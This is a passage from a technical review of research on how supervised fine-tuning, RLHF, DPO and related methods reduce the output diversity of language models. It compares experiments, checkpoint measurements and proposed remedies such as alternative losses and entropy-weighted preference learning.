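Sixteen identical summaries would have an n-gram score of about 0.06, so the largest RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. Yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as those of the SFT model. Picking the best of 64 samples gave slightly lower across-input scores at this size, 0.86 and 0.71. The per-input loss therefore looks robust, but the evidence is much weaker that there is an across-input loss or that best-of-16 avoids one.

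In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that this was because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence, and these answers were much longer. The SFT model may also have had less diversity to lose, because it was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with PPO.

### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

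To test whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve diversity during RLHF, Kirk and colleagues trained models at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values reduced per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse, so changing β did not let them trade quality for variety. If RLHF narrowed the model because the penalty was too weak, raising β should have increased diversity, since it usually broadens the exact optimum.

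The objective does not easily explain this result. Training starts at the SFT model, and raising β moves the optimum closer to it, so a model trained at β = 1 has less distance to cover. Yet its outputs were less diverse than those of models trained with weaker penalties. PPO probably failed to reach the optimum, which would make optimisation a separate cause of lost diversity.

The experiment doesn't show what went wrong, but noise is one possibility. The software estimates the KL divergence from sampled summaries, and a larger β magnifies both the penalty and the errors in that estimate. Random errors alone can narrow a model. If one summary becomes more common by chance, the model samples it more often, and the alternatives get fewer chances to recover. PPO also used each batch of 256 summaries for four updates, so three of the four relied on samples from a slightly older version of the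 model. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward has the correct gradient only when the samples come from the current version. The best learning rate may also differ between values of β.

One could test the optimiser directly by setting every reward to zero and keeping the penalty. The SFT model would then already be the exact optimum, so any loss of diversity would have to come from the optimiser.

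The result covers one model and one task, so stronger penalties may not usually reduce diversity. But it shows that low diversity in a model trained with PPO is poor evidence that the RLHF objective required it.

### Separating the stages and the methods

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. It distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

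Token entropy and diversity of content can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely plots with its first token, then writes a fixed 100-token story for each. It can tell two different stories, but its entropy averages only 0.01 bits per token. Another model might have half a bit of entropy at every token but only swap synonyms within one story. A researcher who measures only token entropy would call the second model fifty times as varied. Karouzos and colleagues, in their study of Olmo 3, report that the 2024 paper traced the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, while other studies attributed collapse in other tasks to DPO or SFT.

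Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared preference-tuning methods on the same starting model. They trained an SFT model from LLaMA 7B on the same kind of instruction data that Kirk and colleagues had used, then separately applied PPO, DPO and two newer methods to it. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the preferred answer while increasing its odds relative to the rejected one, and uses no reference model.

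The methods looked similar when Janiak and colleagues averaged three diversity measures, but on embedding distance alone, the preference-tuned models were generally less varied than the SFT model. The average combines wording, meaning and logical agreement, so it can stay level while variety in meaning falls. This supports Kirk and colleagues' suspicion that their measures, rather than the task, explained the missing effect in instruction following. The similar averages are weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, since all four models also shared an SFT model and training data.

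### The same method with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, varied both the method and the data. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and measured the diversity of Llama's summaries by sampling sixteen for each of 500 prompts. They trained some models only on Reddit posts and then tested them on summarising news articles. They trained others on news through pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model writes a summary of each article and training treats that summary as preferred to the human-written one.

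The win rate in the table is the share of news articles for which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to the human one.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Training data | Win rate on news | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reddit | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT | Reddit and news | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| SFT, then DPO | Reddit | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| SFT, then DPO | News with teacher's summaries | 78.5% | 0.07 to 0.08 |
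| SFT, then GRPO | News with teacher's summaries | 80.2% | 0.25 |

Under DPO, switching from Reddit preferences to the teacher's summaries cut embedding distance by about two thirds. When both methods used the teacher's summaries, GRPO kept about three times as much diversity as DPO and had a slightly higher win rate. At least in this experiment, a model could reach a win rate of about 80% without becoming as narrow as the DPO model. A win rate doesn't show how good the winning summaries are, and the comparison covers only one model and task.

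Karouzos and colleagues suggest that GRPO kept more variety because it trains on the model's own samples and penalizes moving away from the reference model. DPO also uses a reference model, so the samples are the more interesting part of the explanation. DPO raises the probability of the teacher's exact wording relative to that of the human summary. In this stage, GRPO uses the teacher's summaries only through a reward model, which can also give high scores to summaries that are worded differently.

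The DPO model trained on the teacher's summaries learned to open some of its own with "The article discusses" and then say what the author argues and recommends, whether the article was about food trends, a Greek island or football. A search for this pattern found it in about 10% of the model's summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human ones. GPT-5-nano did not penalise the repetition because it was given one summary at a time and each was fluent.

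Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning a model on text from a variety of models can preserve more of the breadth of its outputs than text from only one.

### Does SFT always narrow a model?

If models copy the narrowness of their data, they should also be able to copy its variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with SFT alone. Their measure is the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

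$$C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means its choices are more varied than theirs.

Let $p$ be the people's distribution and $q$ the distribution that a model learns from a limited sample of their answers. If training is repeated on many samples, the average gap is

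$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the total variance of the learned probabilities and $b$ is the difference between their average and $p$. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push towards narrow outputs. Suppose people split 50/50 between two answers. Half of the trained models learn 60/40 and half learn 40/60. The average is right, but every model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can push the other way. If people split 90/10 and a model that started at 50/50 has got only as far as 70/30, its collision probability is 0.58 and theirs is 0.82, so the model is too varied.

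Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With unlimited data, the SFT loss equals the divergence on the right plus a constant. If SFT reduces that divergence to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT can therefore narrow a model when data is scarce, but its loss does not favour narrow outputs when data is unlimited.

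The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose an answer as a member of it. Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but a small amount of training raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

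On programming problems, the two Gemma models initially wrote less varied solutions than human programmers, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The ratio of model to human diversity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved the ratio towards 1 for all four models.

So the narrowness of these instruction-tuned models was reversible, at least on the new task. The experiment doesn't show whether they remained good assistants afterwards. A model can also have a ratio of 1 while giving the wrong answers, for example if 70% of people say yes and 70% of the model's answers are no. The surveys supplied many people's answers to each question, whereas an SFT dataset for an assistant often has one answer per prompt, which may come from another model. Given such data, the diversity losses Zhang and colleagues measured after SFT in Tülu 3 are not surprising.

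### A different loss for the same examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the loss and kept the data the same. The usual loss for SFT, cross-entropy, raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the example contains the third, the scores change in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The loss keeps changing the scores in these directions until the third token has all the probability. If the example is "I like coffee", this lowers the score of "tea", even though "tea" would be just as sensible.

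The alternative, GEM, calculates the reductions from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. At the sharpening used in the main experiment, the changes become about −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. GEM lowers the most likely wrong token more than cross-entropy does, and the rare one less. Its updates also shrink sooner: when the example's token has 95% probability and one other token has the rest, the update's strength is 0.05 under cross-entropy and about 0.015 under GEM.

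Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same answers, which came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. Code quality is the share of programs that passed their tests, and pass@100 is the share of programming problems that at least one of 100 attempts solved.

| Result | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's outputs | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat quality without repeated sampling | 24.5 | 24.9 |
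| Code quality without repeated sampling | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |

GEM raised entropy by about 80% with almost no change in ordinary quality, and the extra variety helped repeated attempts solve more problems. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, hardly changed the entropy. Much of the narrowness after ordinary SFT in this experiment therefore came from the loss function and wasn't necessary for following instructions.

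It is less clear how much GEM differs from raising the temperature. Li and colleagues argue that a higher temperature mostly makes nonsense more likely, whereas GEM protects sensible alternatives. But by their formula, GEM's optimum with unlimited data is the data's distribution at a temperature of about 1.43, so a 90/10 split between two tokens would become about 82/18. Any advantage over raising the temperature of a cross-entropy model must therefore come from how the two losses treat limited data, and the most useful comparison would be with a cross-entropy model at its best temperature.

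*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that as ordinary SFT made a model's single attempts at reasoning tasks more accurate, its chance of success within several attempts fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The paper attributes the drop to the model converging on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question.

A model may also score better on entropy or variety of wording while its outputs remain repetitive in deeper ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less varied even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

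### Larger models and longer recipes

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and some trained only part of the model. Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of the layers to save computation. Skobelev and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. Training every weight of a much larger model could change diversity by a different amount. The OPT results show that size can matter a great deal, since the smallest model lost diversity across inputs and the largest did not, although both lost per-input diversity.

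The experiments show that the method, the data and the loss can each change diversity when the others stay the same. They don't show how much each contributes in a commercial model, whose developers combine many training stages and rarely publish their data.

The effects of separate training stages also don't simply add up. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. In their safety tests, both stages used a teacher's answers to prompts about violence and physical harm. Adding DPO after SFT cut OLMo's safety score on such prompts from 95.6% to 63.1%, but Llama stayed above 95% after the same training. These results measure quality and safety, but if diversity depends as much on the order of stages and the starting model, nobody can predict how much diversity a released model has lost from experiments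 on single stages.

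## Measurements on released models, stage by stage

Researchers can't yet predict how much diversity a model will lose by the end of training, but they can measure the loss after each stage if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, which few do. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Olmo 3, an open model family from late 2025, and in April 2026 Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen of them on fifteen tasks.

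### Three routes from one base model

The thirteen models, each with 7 billion parameters, are a base model and twelve models trained from it. Models in the Think line reason at length before answering. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million answers with worked reasoning from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the line is trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then with RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

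The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples that contain no reasoning. These come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Instruct then has its own DPO stage, with about 260,000 pairs, and the same kind of RLVR as Think.

The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Their reinforcement learning starts from the base model and rewards correct mathematics, working code, instruction following, or a mixture of these.

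Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers to each prompt, deleted any reasoning that came before the answer, and measured the embedding distance between the answers. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | no such stage |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | no such stage |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
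| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The average distance between two answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the sixteen, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording stayed level or rose on many tasks, so a count of distinct phrases would not have shown most of the loss.

The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model. Instruct's SFT stage itself raised diversity, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The wider range of sources probably helped, although further training on any new data might also have raised diversity. DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little diversity left. A researcher who studied only Think would attribute nearly all the loss to SFT, while one who compared Instruct's last three checkpoints would attribute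 it to DPO. This may be why earlier studies of single models disagreed about which stage was responsible.

Preference tuning directly accounts for 4 of the 62 points (6%) that Think lost overall and 23 of the 66 (35%) that Instruct lost. In Tülu 3, a model from 2024, DPO accounted for about 29% of the loss of diversity in poems. Some of the loss at SFT may also come from preference tuning of the teacher models.

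The changes in diversity varied widely between tasks. Both finished models kept over half of the base model's diversity on geometry problems, but only 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37. On stories, Think and Instruct each lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's but were preferred only about half the time, so none of these models wrote stories that were both much better than the base model's and equally varied.

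### What the Olmo comparison can't separate

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows clearly where diversity falls in two training recipes, Think and Instruct, but is weaker on why. The recipes use different data at every stage, and Instruct inherits Think's first round of SFT. Karouzos and colleagues infer from the similar end points, 38% and 34%, that data determines when diversity falls but not how far. Two related models are weak evidence that diversity falls to a common floor.

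The RL-Zero models had no preference tuning, so their 93% isn't evidence that preference tuning can preserve diversity. They also changed less from the base model than Instruct and Think did. On GSM8K they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, while the base model solved 56%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, they averaged 49%, compared with 79% for Think.

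Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more, since the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its diversity on average and the one rewarded for code kept 88%. Their own table gives a reason to doubt this, because on Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the code model kept 56% of the base model's diversity, but a newer version trained longer on code kept 98%.

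The study can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty because all the reinforcement learning stages ran without one. Karouzos and colleagues recommend leaving the penalty out, arguing that this lets the model recover answers that earlier stages suppressed. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the results are mixed, since Think gained 4 points and Instruct lost 5.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

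To find out how much of the loss was harmless, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers software can check. They measured the average distance between all sixteen answers, $D_a$, and between the correct ones only, $D_c$. If a model merely stops making varied mistakes, $D_a$ falls and $D_c$ doesn't. Dividing the fall in $D_c$ by the fall in $D_a$ estimates how much of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

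| Task | Reported share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% |

Most of the diversity lost on HumanEval came from the removal of failed programs, while most of the loss on IFEval was among acceptable answers, so neither side of the general dispute is right for every task.

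The figure for MBPP looks too low. According to the detailed results, distance among all programs fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, and distance among correct programs fell from 0.196 to 0.064. The drop among correct programs is 65% of the drop among all programs. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62%, which would make MBPP similar to mathematics.

The HumanEval figure is based on few problems. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems within sixteen attempts, or at most 23, and measuring distance requires at least two correct programs for the same problem. Think solved about 157. The two averages therefore cover different sets of problems, and the easiest ones probably dominate the base model's average. Training data may also have affected the result, since 21.5% of the text in HumanEval also appeared in Think's SFT data and 30.1% in Instruct's.

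One RL-Zero model shows why the split is needed. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. The average distance among all its outputs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41, so total diversity suggests no loss. Among correct programs, however, the average distance fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

Short arithmetic problems leave little room for variety, so the narrowing on GSM8K is smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. The base model's correct answers amounted to 1.7 effective kinds, and the finished models' to between 1.3 and 1.5.

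### Why other studies find more useful diversity

Shypula and colleagues found more useful variety after preference tuning. They compared models from the same family that differed only in post-training method or size. The two families were Llama 2 with Tülu 2, from 2023, and Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3, from 2024, and the models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 108 programming tasks, the researchers sampled 32 programs, ran them on the same test inputs, and treated two programs as equivalent if every output matched.

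The differences between types of model are effect sizes, in standard deviations. On the diversity score that takes quality into account, models with reinforcement learning beat SFT models by 2.49. DPO models beat them by only 0.39, which could be chance. When only working programs were compared, the models with reinforcement learning trailed the SFT models by 3.12. They scored higher on the first measure because they wrote more working programs, even though those programs were more alike. The lower diversity among working programs agrees with the Olmo results.

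The formula for programs, as printed, exaggerates the effect of failures because it counts a pair as different if one program works and the other doesn't. If half of a model's 32 programs fail and the other half all do the same thing, the model scores 0.52, the same as if all 32 worked and split evenly between two behaviours. A simpler score in the same study, the number of distinct working programs divided by 32, doesn't have this problem.

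The formula for stories, given earlier, also avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 mini rated 100 sets of stories for similarity and quality. When the score included quality, preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations above SFT models, but without quality they scored 2.39 below. A person who wants many usable stories may do better with the tuned model, even though its stories are more alike. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, in both stories and code.

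### How narrow answers affect majority voting

Sampling several answers can improve accuracy even when the user wants only one. Majority voting samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. With sixteen solutions per problem, voting raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%. The RL-Zero models gained between 22 and 26 points, while Think gained 0.4 points.

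Much of this difference comes from Think's high first-attempt accuracy, though Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to Think's near-identical correct answers. Think solved 93% of the problems at the first attempt, so it could have gained at most 7 points, however varied its answers were. Its single answers were also far better than the base model's answers after voting.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think that skipped its reasoning both scored about 49%. Voting added 15 points to RL-Zero-Math's score and 7 to Think's. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as far apart in embedding space as Think's.

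That distance probably isn't the direct cause. Suppose two models each average 50% accuracy. The first gets every problem right half the time and makes scattered mistakes, so the right answer will usually win the vote. The second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so voting adds nothing. Voting helps only when the final answers vary and the right one is the most common, so differences in wording don't help if every solution reaches the same wrong answer.

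Voting lowered the accuracy of every Olmo model on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The Think model's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9% because the misconception was often the most frequent answer.

### Several views in one answer

When a question has no correct answer, a model's answers may become more alike while each one covers more views. Suppose a model that used to recommend the piano twelve times and the guitar four times now explains in every answer when each instrument would suit a child. The answers are all alike, but every parent reads both views instead of one.

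Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment often replaces answers that vary in the same proportions as people's views with a single answer that covers the range of reasonable views. To distinguish the two, they had a language model label each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". A shift from a mixture of "yes" and "no" to a steady "both" lowers per-input diversity without removing either view. They conclude that quality control and this combining of information into one answer explain much of the apparent loss of diversity.

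This is a good reason not to treat embedding distance as a measure of lost opinions, and Karouzos and colleagues accept that their measures can't show which perspectives have disappeared. But the argument applies mainly to advice and information, where one reply can list the points on both sides of a question. One story can't have every plot, and one roll of a die can't give every number. Even with advice and information, if every model gives the same summary of a debate, users of every model miss any view it leaves out.

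### The same answer from different models

Switching from a repetitive model to another helps a user only if the second model gives different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different developers often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the example in September 2026. They labelled each reply by what it compares time to, and neither the labels nor their plots and clustering analysis fit two clusters. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter baseline, described earlier, so they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

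Even a clear finding that finished models are similar wouldn't identify the cause, because companies train on overlapping web text, buy similar preference data and use one another's outputs for SFT. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for the cause in base models, before any tuning. If base models already give high probability to the same outputs, tuning may make them more similar simply by raising those probabilities further.

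Measurements of this kind need only a model's outputs, so they can include closed models. Stage-by-stage measurements are possible only when the developer releases checkpoints. The stage-by-stage results above come from open models of 2023 to 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters. The flagship models of 2026 have had longer and different training, so their diversity could be higher or lower.

### Erased, or only hidden by default

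A tuned model that always recommends the piano may have lost the ability to make a good case for the guitar, may be able to make one after a little more training, or may make one as soon as someone asks. The choice of remedy depends on which of these is true, and ordinary sampling can't distinguish them.

Part of the difficulty is that narrowing begins with the first few words. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, released in 2023 and 2024, by their branching factor. This is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

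$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H}{T}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of an answer in natural units and $T$ is its length. It gives the effective number of plausible next tokens, so a model that always chooses evenly among four has a branching factor of 4. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a later version of the work, reports that alignment sharply concentrates probability early in the answer. Reasoning before answering extends the effect to later positions, and outputs become less sensitive to the sampling method. Adjusting the temperature is therefore a poor test of what a tuned model can still write. Like the token entropy on which it is based, the branching factor can also miss a choice between whole plots.

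Rewording the request is a stronger test. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) reworded the requests for fifteen tasks with a limited set of outcomes, such as naming a random digit or rolling a die. They tested checkpoints from every training stage of two 2024 models, OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. For each task they wrote 100 lead-ins, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid outcomes for each.

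In the base models, the distribution depended heavily on the lead-in, with one favouring 7 and another favouring 1. After SFT, nearly every lead-in produced the same distribution, which closely matched one of the many that the base model had produced. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability further on the main outcomes of that distribution, raising their share by a factor of about 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tülu 3. Random integers from 1 to 500 were an exception, perhaps because there were too many outcomes for the measure to work.

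The result may explain why the favourite number changed from 42 to 97 in janus's test, which simple sharpening can't explain. The favourite can change if tuning makes a model adopt the distribution that a different prompt would have produced. The match may be luck, though, because Samanta and colleagues picked the seed that came closest among 100 candidates. They also found that a base distribution from one model family could predict the tuned behaviour of the other, which suggests that some of these seeds are common patterns in written text.

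The 100 lead-ins vary in tone but all ask for the same thing in ordinary prose. But janus obtained a fairly even spread of numbers from text-davinci-002 with a prompt that imitated a Python session. So the failure of small rewordings shows that a user is unlikely to come across the variety, but doesn't prove that it is gone.

Karouzos and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, concluded that changes in how people use a finished model can't solve the problem alone. Their evidence is that diversity didn't recover on any task when Think answered without reasoning. On most tasks that is right, or nearly so, but their results for summaries tell a different story:

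| Summarisation task | Distance, base model | Distance, Think | Distance, Think without reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate, Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

When it answered without reasoning, Think recovered 84% of the lost distance on Reddit posts and 69% on the first set of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety must come from bad summaries. Even so, the result contradicts the statement that none of the lost diversity recovers.

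Prompting results also count against such a broad conclusion. Verbalized Sampling and prompts that name the kind of variety a task needs have both made tuned models' outputs more diverse with little loss of quality. Karouzos and colleagues didn't try either method on Olmo 3.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

If a model still gives good answers on request, training has hidden them rather than erased them. But strong one-sided training can also damage the model's ability to respond to the request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model takes one perspective unless told otherwise, from a loss of in-context steerability, where it no longer adopts another perspective even when explicitly instructed to.

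They trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. On the scale from collectivism to individualism, for example, one action puts the group first and the other puts personal choice first. For each of six such scales, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each end. They kept back a third of the questions, and all those about work and family, for testing.

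The models were Llama 3.1 (2024), GPT-4.1 mini (2025) and Gemma 4 (2026). All three went through SFT. GPT-4.1 mini also went through DPO, and Llama 3.1 through RLHF. Dierking and colleagues then asked each model, on the test questions, which action it recommends, which it recommends if it must follow a stated value, and which action expresses that value.

After SFT on a small fraction of the training data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to follow the opposite value. They also got worse, at a similar rate, at recognising which action expressed the opposite value. The effects appeared under SFT, DPO and RLHF, and carried over to questions about work and family.

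A weaker KL penalty made both problems worse, as theory predicts. Kirk and colleagues had found the reverse in PPO training, where a stronger penalty reduced diversity. The optimiser may explain the difference. Dierking and colleagues had only two possible answers to consider, so they could calculate the expected reward and the penalty exactly, without sampling noise. Their result therefore supports the view that faulty optimisation, rather than the penalty itself, caused the loss of diversity in the PPO experiment.

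The scores suggest that the models had not forgotten the other perspective. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both values to the right actions. Blind guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time, yet the most heavily trained Llama models scored near zero. They were picking the trained side whichever value the prompt described, which looks like a habit that overrides the question.

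Second, some models that no longer selected the opposing action from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. Third, a small amount of SFT on the recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90% on test questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had not erased the underlying distinction. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned how to respond to prompts of that form.

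These experiments reinforce a single value with nothing to counteract it, and Dierking and colleagues say the experiments aren't meant to describe deployed models. A commercial assistant trains on many kinds of request, including instructions to adopt a role, which should help preserve steerability. But the repaired models had both a narrow default and good steerability, so developers who want a predictable default don't have to give up the alternatives.

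Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the collapse during training. The developer specifies how often each perspective $s$ should appear, as a distribution $q(s)$, and adds a second penalty with weight λ for departing from it. If β is the weight of the usual KL penalty, the best distribution over perspectives is

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

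where $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the distribution at the optimum of ordinary RLHF. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give two perspectives 99% and 1%, and the developer wants them equally often. With λ equal to β, the result is 91% and 9%. With λ nine times as large, it is 61% and 39%. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as they were under RLHF, so the model still favours the best answers on each side.

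A practical version was tested on a Llama 3 8B model in two settings. A reward pushed the model towards one end of one cultural scale, while the new penalty was meant to keep its answers on another scale close to a target mixture. The model moved to the rewarded end of the first scale, and its answers on the second came closer to the target. The practical version pools answers from many prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, without varying its answers to any single question.

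## Tests of alternative methods: can diversity be kept at equal quality?

Dierking and colleagues' penalty requires developers to specify in advance how often each perspective should appear. Other methods try to keep variety without this requirement. If one of them kept more variety among good outputs than RLHF or DPO at the same level of alignment, it would refute the strong claim that the loss is necessary, though a smaller loss might still be unavoidable.

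Equal quality scores are convincing only if the judge is independent of the reward model used in training, since a model can learn to exploit that reward model's errors. The result must also hold on tasks not used in training and when the standard model is sampled at its best temperature.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

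The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over the tuned model's answers, so penalising it favours answers that are likely under the reference model. Subtracting the entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give entropy its own weight, α:

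$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

They call this Soft Preference Learning (SPL). The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}\;\propto\;G_\beta(y)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature for whole answers. If the ordinary target gives two answers 90% and 10%, setting α/β to 2 changes this to 75% and 25%. Raising α also flattens the odds that come from the reference model, so it can change the ratio between two equally rewarded answers, which changing β alone cannot do.

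The ordinary temperature setting acts on each token separately, so the risk of an unsuitable word adds up over a long answer. SPL's target leaves the ranking of whole answers by probability unchanged, which Slocum and colleagues consider an important advantage.

The formula doesn't fully explain why SPL would avoid nonsense, though. Suppose an answer is one token long, five tokens are suitable and 30,000 are unsuitable, and the reference model gives each unsuitable token a probability of one in 100 million. Ignoring rewards, α/β = 11 makes the unsuitable tokens together over 1,000 times as likely as the suitable ones. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus did produce gibberish, but Slocum and colleagues report that SPL's outputs never became mostly nonsensical, even at α/β = 11. This is probably because they trained with a DPO-style loss on a fixed set of fluent answers, so the model never came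 close to the exact optimum.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They kept β at 0.1 and varied α/β from 1, which is ordinary DPO, to 11. They sampled the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three methods that discard unlikely tokens. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL did better than DPO with ordinary temperature changes in all nine plots, and better than every sampling method in six.

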